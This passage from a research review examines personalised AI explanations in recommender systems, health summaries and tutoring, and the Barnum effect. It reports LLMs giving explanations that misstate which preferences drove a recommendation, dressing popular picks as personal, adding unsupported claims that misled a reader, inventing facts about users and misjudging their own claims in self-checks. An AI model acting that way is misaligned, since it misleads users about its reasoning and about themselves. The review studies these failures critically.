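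The synopsis may also have done well because it came with better recommendations. It always accompanied the film that the largest number of workers had recommended to that person, excluding films already used for the other explanations. A film that several strangers independently choose for someone is probably a safer choice than one worker's favourite, and participants rated explanations much higher when they liked the film. The study also had only about 30 ratings for each kind of explanation, too few to detect small differences.

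### A larger study with a different result

Feng and colleagues ran their experiment with 759 adults in the United States. Participants picked the films they had seen from a list of popular ones, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended other films until it reached one they had not seen. One group saw no explanations, one saw only generic explanations, and one saw explanations that connected the new film to up to four films they had already watched. The researchers call this last kind "contextualised" because the system had a record of what people had watched but not of what they had liked. This report counts these explanations as personalised because they use data about the viewer.

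Participants used seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into four averages:

| | No explanation | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Appeal and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Practical help | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Personalised explanations scored significantly higher than generic ones on every measure except practical help. But half of the 0.49-point difference in willingness to watch arose because people who saw generic explanations were less willing than people who saw none.

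Participants may have disliked the tone of the generic explanations. In the published example for *Interstellar*, the generic text describes the film as "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the personalised text compares it to *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. The researchers kept the two kinds similar in length and had two experts check their quality, but someone who disliked the generic tone might have preferred the personalised text whether or not they had seen the three films. The researchers could have tested this by including explanations that cited another viewer's films.

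The simple comparisons also overstate the certainty of the results because they treat all the ratings as if they came from different people, although each person could rate up to ten films. In the researchers' regression, which allows for repeated ratings, personalised explanations raised understanding and trust by 0.42 points and willingness to watch by 0.28 compared with no explanation, but the gains in appeal and practical help were no longer significant. A smaller experiment with 140 people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave broadly similar results, though some of its differences were not significant.

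Interviews with 30 people help explain the effect on trust. One woman trusted an explanation because it mentioned films she had seen and described their characters correctly. It was sensible to check what she could, but a model can describe *Inception* correctly and still be wrong about whether she will enjoy *Interstellar*. Another woman said the connection to films she had already watched motivated her decision most. Others found the detail excessive, and many judged the film as well as the explanation, although the researchers had asked only about the latter.

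Several differences in design could account for the gap between this study and the earlier ones:

| | Balog and Radlinski | Silva and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rated explanations | 107 | 94 | 759 |
| Writer of personalised text | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Generic text | Search-engine synopsis | Written by the same model | Written by the same model |
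| Data about the viewer | Described tastes and six films | Six liked or disliked films | Films watched |
| Films | Seen and unseen | Familiar and unfamiliar | Unseen only |
| Kinds of text per person | Both | Both | One |

Using unseen films probably mattered, because Silva and colleagues also found that personalised explanations did relatively better for films people did not know. However, people can know a good deal about a popular film without having seen it. The larger sample also gave Feng and colleagues a better chance of detecting modest effects.

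The choice of questions also affects the results. The score for understanding and trust includes a question about whether the text helps people understand the basis of the recommendation. An explanation that names the viewer's own films is almost bound to score well on that question. The synopsis scored badly on it in 2020, and Silva and colleagues did not ask about it.

All three studies asked whether the explanation helps people judge how much they will like the film. Feng and colleagues included this question in their score for practical help, which did not differ significantly between personalised and generic explanations. The other two studies found no overall advantage for personalised explanations on this question. The studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. Personalised explanations can make a recommendation seem better founded and more attractive, but people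 did not clearly find them more useful for predicting their own enjoyment.

### Why willingness to watch is not accuracy

Participants in the study by Feng and colleagues did not watch the film and report back afterwards. Suppose that Anna expects to give *Dark Water* three out of five after reading a generic explanation, and four after reading a personalised one. If she watches it and gives it four, the personalised explanation improved her prediction. If she gives it two, it doubled her error from one point to two. In both cases, the personalised explanation would have made her more willing to watch the film.

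Balog and Radlinski mention that effectiveness can be measured objectively by comparing ratings before and after viewing. They used immediate ratings instead, to compare seven goals on an equal footing. Feng and colleagues took most of their questions from that study, so they also measured people's impressions at the moment of recommendation.

A good explanation should sometimes make people less willing to watch a film. One man told the interviewers that the recommended films did not interest him and that he felt he understood they weren't for him. If he was right, the explanations had helped him avoid films he wouldn't have liked, but his low willingness to watch would have counted against them.

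Using viewing history adds another source of error. Feng and colleagues warn that LLMs tend to treat a film someone has watched as one they liked. If Anna walked out of *Gladiator*, an LLM might still recommend another film to her because it has similar fight scenes. That explanation would fit her viewing history but misrepresent her taste.

Even questions about usefulness may partly measure persuasion. In Silva and colleagues' analysis, the best predictor of whether people thought an explanation helped them judge a film was how convincing they found it. This may be because good evidence is both convincing and useful, but people who have just been persuaded may also feel well informed. Ratings from a single moment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

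### Explanations that cite the wrong films

None of these experiments tested whether the explanations were faithful. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were closer to justifications, which give a reason to watch a film without necessarily describing how the system picked it.

For his dissertation, Silva tested the faithfulness of explanations from four newer models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B. He reused the film preferences of the 94 participants and added 100 music playlists and book ratings from 100 readers. Each model recommended items and explained its choices. Silva then reran the model on every possible subset of a person's list and recorded whether it made the same recommendation.

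From these runs he calculated each item's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a team's result. For item i on a list of n items, it is

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [f(S with i) − f(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

The sum covers every subset S that leaves out item i. f is 1 if the model makes the recommendation from a given subset and 0 if it doesn't, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of these subsets that are the same size as S. The formula averages the effect of adding the item to subsets of each size, then averages across the sizes.

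Suppose Anna lists only *Interstellar* and *Gladiator*, and the model recommends *Dark Water* whenever *Interstellar* is on the list. *Interstellar* has a value of 1 because adding it always produces the recommendation, and *Gladiator* has a value of 0 because adding it never changes the result. If the model recommended *Dark Water* only when both films were listed, each would have a value of 0.5. A negative value means that adding a film tends to prevent the recommendation.

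In one of Silva's examples, Mixtral recommended *The Godfather* with the explanation that the person might enjoy it because they liked action-packed films such as *Terminator 2* and *Charlie's Angels*. Both films had negative values (−0.25 and −0.15), meaning they had made the recommendation less likely. The explanation left out the most influential film, *Thelma & Louise* (0.45). It did correctly mention three horror films that the person disliked, all of which had contributed. The person could confirm every statement about their tastes and still have no way of knowing that the explanation was wrong about what had influenced the recommendation.

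Silva counted an item as important if its value was above 0.1. For films worth watching, GPT-4o's explanations cited on average 77% of the important films, and 72% of the films they cited were important. The other three models cited 67% to 70% of the important films, and 61% to 72% of the films they cited were important. All four did much worse on books. GPT-4o's explanations for recommended books cited only 19% of the important books, and 28% of the books they cited were important.

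These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. In the *Godfather* example, four of the person's six films were important, so if films were cited at random, about 67% of the citations would be important. The misleading explanation scored 60% on this measure and covered 75% of the important films. It cited films that had counted against the recommendation, but this lowered its scores no more than citing films that made no difference would have. It also left out the most influential film, which lowered them no more than leaving out any other important film. Silva therefore also used a measure that accounts for the sign and size of each film's influence, and this explanation scored below zero on it.

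Silva notes that a high score would not prove an explanation is faithful, because a model can name the right films and give the wrong reason for their influence. A low score is more informative, although his title matching could miss indirect references. The results are good evidence that these models often misreported which preferences mattered. But no viewers rated these explanations, so the test can't show whether people prefer faithful ones.

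### Popular films presented as personal picks

A generic recommendation can also come with a personalised explanation. In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared three recommenders for films and music. Two used the person's history, and the third offered everyone the most popular items. The researchers explained each recommendation with a fixed template and with LLM-written texts, most of which drew on the person's profile and recent choices. Another LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, then scored the explanations from 1 to 5, and no people rated them.

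When the explanations came from templates, film recommendations based on similar viewers scored 3.76 on average and those based on popularity scored 2.34. When an LLM wrote the explanations in the voice of a critic, using the person's profile, the averages were 4.34 and 4.18. The recommendations were the same, but the gap between the two recommenders shrank from 1.42 points to 0.16.

The transparency scores are especially odd, since transparency was supposed to measure how well a text conveyed the reasoning behind a recommendation. The judge gave 1.92 to the templates for popular films, which correctly described the film as popular, and about 3.5 to the LLM texts that used the person's profile, even though the recommender had not used that profile. The LLM's instructions mentioned that the recommendations followed general trends, so some of its texts may have included this. The judge seems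 to have rewarded a plausible link to the person's tastes over a correct account of the system.

An LLM judge is weak evidence about human readers. This one gave nearly identical average scores for persuasiveness and satisfaction, never more than 0.03 points apart, so it probably wasn't measuring them separately. Oshchepkov and Tommasel call for human studies and warn that explanations that don't reflect how the system works could lead people to trust its recommendations. The study by Silva and colleagues provides some human evidence for that concern, because personalised explanations made randomly chosen films, as well as recommended ones, seem a better match for people's tastes. But participants rated the explanations and were not asked to identify which films the system had chosen for them.

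## Explanations matched to a reader's traits or knowledge

The film studies based their personalised explanations on films that people had watched or liked. Designers can also use facts about readers, such as their age, personality or how much they already know. A system might give Anna a short explanation because she is impatient, or a technical one because she studied film. Several experiments on this kind of personalisation tested what people understood, and one recorded how often they accepted wrong advice.

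### Which traits mattered

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked whether such traits are worth using at all. They recruited 149 people online to check comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label and charted their weights. In one comment about political correctness, the word "bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.030.

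Participants had 20 minutes to work through up to 100 comments and could correct the labels and weights. They then rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, and answered 12 questions about how it worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) predicted how much people engaged with the explanations or how well they understood the system. None predicted engagement, and only age and openness predicted understanding. Older people and those higher in openness scored lower. In the regression, someone 20 years older scored about 1.1 points lower, and each extra point on the seven-point openness scale was associated with a score about half a point lower. Age and the five personality traits together accounted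 for about 11% of the variation in scores.

People who scored higher on openness also trusted the system less, but the overall statistical model for that result was not significant. Nimmo and colleagues have doubts about both openness results because their ten-question personality test measures openness less reliably than longer tests do. Experience with AI made no difference, but almost everyone rated theirs at 4 or below on a 0–10 scale, so the study could hardly compare novices with experts.

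How well people felt they understood the system was almost unrelated to how well they did on the questions (a correlation of 0.014). People who felt they understood it tended to trust it slightly more (a correlation of 0.20), whether or not they were right.

### Why a single explanation can't test personalisation

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and question whether researchers should pursue explanations personalised to fine-grained traits. But everyone in their study saw the same kind of explanation, and the case for personalising depends on how people would have done with another kind.

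Suppose that half of a system's users are patient and half are impatient, and that the system can show either highlighted words or a full paragraph. Here are some invented scores out of 15:

| | Highlighted words | Full paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Patient readers | 9 | 12 |
| Impatient readers | 9 | 6 |

A study that showed everyone the highlighted words would find no link between patience and understanding. Yet the average score would be 10.5 if each group got the version it scores higher with, compared with 9 if everyone got the same version, whichever one it was.

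A trait can predict how well readers understand explanations without being useful for personalising them. If older readers score 7 with highlights and 8 with a paragraph, and younger readers score 10 with highlights and 11 with a paragraph, age predicts understanding. But personalising by age would achieve nothing, because both groups do better with the paragraph.

A test of personalisation needs at least two versions of the explanation, so researchers can see whether the better one depends on the reader. The results from Nimmo and colleagues are some evidence against large differences between lay readers for this one kind of explanation. Even the effect of age may have had little to do with explanations, since some of the 12 questions were about how to use the software.

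### The same six sentences in a different order

The best evidence for personalisation comes from an experiment that changed only the order of the sentences. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) first asked 122 people to read about four everyday offers, including a mobile-phone plan and a meal-kit service, and to write freely about how they saw each one. Each offer came with six facts, covering the price, how to get there or get access, what it included, what the experience would be like, availability, and terms of use.

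Software then estimated which facts each person had written about, how prominent each fact was, and which ones they tended to mention in the same passage. It averaged these estimates over the four texts to make a profile. It ordered each new explanation from the most to the least prominent kind of fact, then moved one fact so that the pair the person most often mentioned together were next to each other. If Anna often wrote about prices and travel together, an explanation of why she might enjoy a concert would start with the ticket price and then tell her how to get there.

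In a later session, participants read recommendations for a film screening, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each explanation had six sentences with fixed wording, and each participant saw one explanation in each of four sentence orders. After the text disappeared, they answered two multiple-choice questions about it, one on a single fact and one that required combining facts.

| Source of the order | Correct answers | Felt they understood | Found the order natural | Would accept the recommendation |
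|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 54.9% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 27.9% | 41.0% |
| Average of the other 121 profiles | 63.9% | 34.4% | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| An LLM given the reader's profile | 73.0% | 44.3% | 37.7% | 45.9% |

The comparison with another participant's profile is especially strong. Each profile supplied the order once for its owner and once for a different reader who spoke the same language, so both conditions used the same 122 orders and had the same share of clear ones. Length, wording and the amount of information were also the same, and nobody knew whose order they were reading. The match between reader and order is therefore the likely cause of the 20-point difference. None of the film experiments had a control like this.

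The other two comparisons are less informative. Nearly everyone in the average condition got an order based on nearly the same profile, and that order may just have been poor. The LLM was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so a current model might do better. Mistral-7B's order still beat the reader's own order for the concert, by 78.3% to 73.4%.

The ratings moved in the same direction as comprehension. People were nearly twice as likely to say they had understood when the order was their own, and more likely to find the order natural. Fewer said that reading took a lot of effort (23.0% against 36.1% in each of the other conditions), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. There was also no reliable difference in how many people would accept the recommendation, so the personalised order seems to have informed people without persuading them. This is unusual,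 because in earlier studies by Tintarev and Masthoff, cited by Munduku and Negre, personalised explanations made people more satisfied but less effective in their decisions.

A twenty-point gain is large for a change in the order of six short sentences, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment. Participants came from lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students, and they answered only eight questions in total. Because they answered from memory, the personalised order may have helped them remember the facts more than understand them. Longer reading does not explain the gain, since the typical reading time was slightly shorter with the personalised order (38 seconds, against 40 to 42). The experiment also had no condition that used priorities people had stated outright, so asking people what matters to them might work just as well.

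The experiment also had no right or wrong recommendations. It shows that readers can take in more from an explanation that suits them, but not that they get better at noticing a bad one.

### Health summaries written after a conversation

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people with no medical training to read plain-language summaries of six medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health evidence. Experts wrote the first three summaries. For the other three, participants asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a personalised summary based on the review's abstract and the conversation.

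The 50 participants scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions about the personalised summaries and 9.03 on those about the expert-written ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% CI 0.21 to 1.39). Of these participants, 27 scored higher with the personalised summaries and 13 scored lower.

Participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities the researchers asked about, by an average of 0.29 points out of 5. As in the sentence-order experiment, average ratings and average comprehension rose together. But individual participants' ratings were almost unrelated to their comprehension, with no correlation above 0.08 in size.

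Several things besides personalisation could explain the improvement:

- Participants had a conversation about the review before they read the personalised summary, and may have learned the answers from that.
- The personalised summaries were shorter, at 285 words on average against 398.
- Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped with the later ones. Scores did not rise steadily within either half, which is some evidence against this.
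- Readers never saw a generic summary by the same LLM, so the comparison mixes personalisation with a change of author.

Chan and colleagues defend their comparison with expert summaries by citing earlier research in which people understood human-written summaries better than LLM-written ones. Expert summaries are therefore hard to beat, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the personalised text from that of the conversation. A third group that talked to the chatbot and then read a generic summary could have helped separate them. The sample may also be unusual, because the study counted only the 50 people who completed all of it, out of 83 who started.

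The conversation seems to have misled some readers. The researchers read the chats of five people who scored more than one point lower with the personalised summaries than with the expert ones. One had asked about programmes to improve children's health in childcare settings. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, but the review had found that they made little or no difference to children's diet or physical activity. The participant then chose answers that contradicted the review. Another person spent the conversation asking what technical terms meant, then got several questions about the results wrong. These five had done unusually well on the expert summaries, so some of the fall may be chance, but the childcare case is a clear example of plausible background information displacing an accurate finding.

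The researchers tested for errors more widely by having five LLMs write personalised and generic summaries. They gave the models either a list of facts about a reader or the same facts as a first-person story. They then checked the background explanations that the models had added against research abstracts in PubMed, a medical database. The table shows the share of these added claims that the abstracts supported:

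| Model | Generic | With a list of facts | With a first-person story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 51.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 60.6% | 50.5% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.8% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.6% | 45.6% | 53.4% |

The share of supported claims fell for every model with both methods. Some claims judged unsupported may still be true, because another LLM judged them using only five short extracts per claim. Statements that simplified the original abstract were much more reliable. For GPT-5.2, the abstract supported 97.6% of these in generic summaries, 95.2% with a list of facts and 92.3% with a story. The main risk is in what a model adds to help a particular reader, which a lay reader can't check against the abstract.

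Chan and colleagues also looked for summaries that introduced or strengthened a bias about a social group. They found none from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Qwen3 4B did this in 6.5% of its summaries when given a first-person story, and the other two models did so in 1.5% or fewer. The models wrote these summaries using profiles, but wrote the ones the 50 participants read using the participants' questions, so the rates don't measure how many errors the participants saw. They also don't measure whether readers would have noticed the errors.

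### Preferred explanations and wrong advice

One experiment did measure whether people noticed wrong advice. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2025; a different Silva from the one behind the film studies) had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an AI suggested a direction and explained its suggestion with a sentence, a picture with important areas highlighted, or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no steps). About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a giveaway, such as a reference to the weather, that participants had learned to look for.

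In a first study with 30 people, most participants liked the sentences best. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures. But the researchers found no sign that individuals did best with the kind of explanation they preferred, though with only 30 people they could have missed a moderate effect.

A second study, with 60 people, therefore compared several ways of choosing an explanation for each person. One followed the person's preferences, which the system learned by asking after each junction whether they wanted more explanations of that kind. Another followed performance, using the kinds with which the person had made fewer mistakes. A balanced method combined the two:

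chance of showing each kind = λ × (chance based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance).

The value of λ depended on a neural network's prediction of which way the driver would turn. If a correct turn was 80% likely, λ was 0.8, and the driver's preferences counted most. If a wrong turn was 80% likely, λ was 0.2. Suppose Anna likes pictures but does better with sentences, so that her preferences give sentences a 20% chance and her performance gives them a 70% chance. The system would show her a sentence 30% of the time when a correct turn was 80% likely, and 60% of the time when a wrong turn was 80% likely.

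People accepted significantly less wrong advice with the balanced method than when the system followed only their preferences. They also took fewer unnecessary steps, which suggests they had not simply become more suspicious, since rejecting good advice would also have led them into roadblocks. Yet at the junctions they gave better feedback when the system followed only their preferences, asking to see more of the explanations with which they made worse decisions.

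The balanced method also led people to accept less wrong advice than explanations chosen at random, but it did no better than giving everyone sentences. The researchers take this to mean that balancing works as well as the best generic explanation, without needing a prior study to identify it. This goes further than the data allow, because each participant compared the balanced method with only one of four alternatives. Each comparison therefore probably involved about 15 people, and a difference that is not significant in such a small group could still be large. The significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 and came from many comparisons.

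The balanced method also has a practical problem, because it needed the right direction as an input to detect when someone was about to go wrong. An assistant with that information could simply recommend the right direction. In real use, the system would have to assess people's performance from past cases whose answers had since become known.

### Knowledge compared with personality

Matching an explanation to a reader's knowledge might help more than matching it to their personality. Readers can't follow a sentence that depends on a word they don't know, but introverts and extraverts can probably follow the same sentence equally well.

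*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best support for this. In three experiments with 199, 191 and 203 people, each participant read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of difficulty, the kind of design that Nimmo and colleagues lacked. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the plainest summary. People who knew more found all three about equally good, but they skipped more of the plainest one, and the part that readers most often skipped was the study's limitations. In this case, a badly matched explanation could make readers overconfident because they skip the reasons for doubt, even though every sentence in it was accurate.

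August and colleagues measured reading experience and skipping, which are not the same as understanding. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested performance directly. Users of a business software platform took two short timed exams about the software with help from an AI assistant. In one exam, the assistant gave novices plain, detailed answers with step-by-step instructions, and experts short answers with more jargon. In the other, it did not adapt its answers to the user's expertise.

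The 13 people in the analysis got 62.0% of the questions right with personalised answers and 58.1% without, counting only questions on which they had used the assistant. Novices improved from 49.2% to 56.0% and experts from 68.3% to 74.2%, while people in between fell from 56.3% to 51.3%. With four or five people in each group, any of these changes could be due to chance. Participants rated the personalised answers as more helpful (3.08 against 2.84 out of 5) but slightly harder to understand and slightly less suited to their expertise. Time pressure may explain this, because the answers for novices were long. When four of the novices later compared answers at leisure, they found the personalised version easier to understand 86% of the time.

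The experiment on health summaries supports the idea less, because neither health literacy nor familiarity with the topic predicted who gained most from the personalised versions. That result is also weak, because the sample was small and many participants scored close to full marks.

Matching explanations to personality has worked better than the hypothesis predicts. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, studied a tutoring program that gives students hints on logic problems and can explain why it gave each hint. An earlier study of the same program, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), found that students low in conscientiousness learned more with these explanations, while highly conscientious students did not benefit. Students with a low "need for cognition", who don't enjoy mental effort, gave the explanations less attention.

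Bahel and colleagues recruited students who were low in both traits. For some of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they closed it within 27 seconds. The rest had to click a button to see the explanation. The first group spent an average of 34 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 7 seconds for the second group. The first group's scores also improved by 70% of the maximum possible amount between tests before and after the session, compared with 20% for the second group.

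That difference is very large for a window that opens by itself, and it comes from only 20 students in one group and 16 in the other. Both groups also received explanations with the same content, so the experiment did not test text written to suit a personality. Most importantly, it included no students who were high in these traits, so it cannot show whether the automatic window helps only some students or is a better design for everyone. The earlier study suggests that highly conscientious students might not benefit, but nobody has tried the new design on them.

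The students who learned more rated the explanations slightly worse and tended to find them more confusing and distracting, though these differences were not significant.

Other studies also suggest that both personality and knowledge can matter. Bahel and colleagues describe an experiment by Hostetter and others in which a probability tutor gave different reasons to students who wanted to learn and to students who wanted to finish quickly, and the personalised reasons improved learning. Nimmo and colleagues, though sceptical, cite work by Takami and others in which explanations based on students' personalities were more effective than conventional ones. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better at an assembly task when the assistant used only technical terms they knew.

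No study has matched the same explanations to knowledge for some readers and to personality for others, so the hypothesis remains untested. The evidence fits somewhat better with a different distinction, based on whether the designers had evidence of how such readers handled similar material. The personalised sentence order used what people had written about similar offers, and the driving system used mistakes people had made on the same task. The tutoring program used personality, but only because earlier students with those traits had skipped explanations that could have helped them. Age, gender or a stated liking for pictures gives much less information about how readers will handle the material.

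### When the system misjudges the reader

Personalisation can also fail because the model doesn't match its explanation to the intended reader. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Human judges who did not know the intended audience identified it correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance and 79% for explanations that the researchers had picked from websites. Readers also found the GPT-4 versions about 20% less suited to their needs.

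The GPT-4 version in that study dates from 2023, but newer models have had similar trouble. In *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro explained work plans for teams of robots and people to AI experts, to finance or administrative staff, and to the general public. Judges recognised the intended audience 49.8% of the time in one set of explanations and 62.4% in another. An explanation "personalised" in this way may suit other readers just as well.

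A system may also be wrong about the reader. Li and colleagues had considered detecting expertise automatically from people's questions, because experts had written longer questions with more jargon in the platform's earlier records. But in the exam, novices' questions averaged 20 words and experts' 11, and novices used more technical terms, because they often copied the exam question almost word for word. An assistant relying on this method would have given the novices short answers full of jargon. The researchers also observed that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements, so the novices would also have been less able to tell when those answers were untrue.

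## Trust in unsupported claims presented as personal

A system can seem perceptive to a reader even when it has almost no information about them. People tend to accept a vague, general description as an accurate account of themselves when they believe it was written for them. Psychologists call this the personal validation effect, the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. LLMs can write such descriptions for anyone, and they also make specific claims about users that aren't based on anything they were told. Most of the research covers either what models write or what people believe, and very little covers both.

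### Thirty-nine identical personality sketches

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, ambitions and so on. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

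The students rated the sketch and the questionnaire from 0 to 5. Thirty-four gave the sketch a 4 or 5 for revealing their basic characteristics, and its average rating was about 4.3. Thirty-eight gave the questionnaire a 4 or 5 for revealing personality.

The students may have been right that the sketch described them. On average they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves, and Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, point out that people accept many such statements because they fit. The mistake was to credit the questionnaire, since a statement that is true of nearly everyone is no evidence that a test can tell one person from another. One student accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

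The same could happen with a film recommendation. If Anna reads "You love a gripping story, but some nights you just want to switch off", she may agree and conclude that the system understands her taste. The statement is accurate, but it gives her no reason to expect that she will enjoy *Dark Water*.

Forer had no control group, so he couldn't show that it mattered whether students thought the sketch was personal. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson that tested this. One group read that a general description was specifically for them, and another read that it was true of people in general. The first group rated it more accurate. Several later experiments found the same, but two found no significant difference.

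Readers are better at recognising general descriptions when researchers ask whether the text is specific to them. In 1977, Greene asked students whether a general description was accurate and whether it described them as a unique person. They said it was accurate but could apply just as well to their classmates. Harris and Greene later compared general descriptions with results from a real personality test and with the same results reversed. Students rated the general descriptions as the most accurate and the least individual of the three. Dickson and Kelly also cite evidence that people can often tell true feedback from false when it is specific. Asking Anna whether a text could have been sent to anyone might therefore reveal more than asking her how accurate it is.

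### Favourable predictions about investors

In an MIT master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) tried a similar deception with AI predictions. The 238 participants gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Lee told them they would receive personalised predictions about their future investing from three sources: astrology, their personality and an AI that had analysed their behaviour.

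In fact, Lee and her collaborators had prepared all the predictions in advance. They randomly assigned 119 people to favourable predictions, which described the reader as a rational investor whose portfolio would do better than average. The other 119 read that they were impulsive and that their portfolio would do worse than average. Participants then rated each prediction on seven-point scales. These are the averages over the three sources:

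| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

Lee reports that, after adjusting for participants' characteristics, favourable predictions scored 36% higher for validity, 42% for personalisation, 27% for reliability and 22% for usefulness. All four differences were significant, but the percentages depend on where the scale starts. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the 36% would become 48%.

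The personalisation result is the most striking, because neither version contained anything personal. People seem to have judged how well a text was tailored to them partly by whether they liked what it said. This is a reason for caution about the film studies, which asked viewers how well an explanation matched their tastes.

Lee told everyone that the predictions were personal and compared only favourable and unfavourable content, so the experiment did not test whether calling a prediction personal makes people believe it. The predictions were unsupported, and some were probably true, although Lee describes them as demonstrably false. If more participants were careful investors than impulsive ones, they were right to find the favourable version more valid. Dickson and Kelly note the same difficulty in older studies, where making a description more flattering also changed how many people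 it fitted. Lee could have used the records of the investment game to give some people predictions that matched how they had played and others predictions that contradicted it.

Participants rated the AI's predictions about as valid as those based on personality, and rated both about two-thirds of a point higher than those based on astrology. The gap in perceived validity between favourable and unfavourable predictions was similar for all three sources. It was not significantly smaller among more analytical thinkers.

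Lee also describes an experiment in which crowd workers scored personalised film recommendations slightly lower than non-personalised ones, though the difference was not significant. The effect may be weaker when people judge a film than when they read about themselves.

### Invented facts about users

Forer used statements that were vague enough to fit most people. LLMs often make more specific claims. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users. One user, for example, worked as a software engineer, had been rock climbing at the weekend and had a cat that knocked over his coffee. The models carried out six tasks for each user.

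Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified all 143,616 claims that the answers made about the users. Claims counted as supported if they restated a fact or could be inferred from one in a single common-sense step. They counted as unsupported if they relied on a stereotype or had no basis.

| Task | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
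| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday present | 27.0% |

The average across models was 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

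These figures partly reflect the tasks. A user who asks an AI what it thinks her home looks like is asking for a guess, and the researchers told the models to be specific and personalised. An unsupported claim can also be true, because the judge counted lucky guesses as unsupported. The 27% for birthday presents is more worrying, since the models could have chosen a present based on the hobbies they already knew about.

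Whether users would notice an unsupported claim depends on what it is about. The engineer knows what his flat looks like, but he might accept a guess about what stresses him, as people accepted Forer's statements. The models also made more unsupported claims about users who fitted a stereotype (44.8%) than about users who defied one (37.0%). Guesses about the first group are presumably right more often, so those users would find it harder to tell that the model was guessing. The users were fictional, though, so the study has no data on how many of the claims real people would believe.

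Models' assessments of their own claims were a poor guide for choosing between models. Sun and colleagues asked each model to review its answers and label its claims using the same categories as the judge. Qwen3-8B labelled only 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the judge labelled 48.7% of them as unsupported, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58.2% of its own claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, so models that labelled a smaller share of their claims as unsupported tended to have a larger share labelled that way by the judge.

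This is probably because the models applied different standards. Some rated almost any inference as reasonable, while others flagged most of theirs. The share of claims a model flags therefore depends on its strictness as well as its behaviour, just as the share of answers a person accepts depends on response bias as well as discrimination. A single model's standard stays roughly the same, and the self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. They scored between 0.58 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at picking out the answers in which the judge found more unsupported claims.

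The negative correlation is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, and excluding the two models with the lowest self-reported rates weakens the correlation to about −0.33. But even if the correlation were zero, self-reports would not help anyone choose a model.

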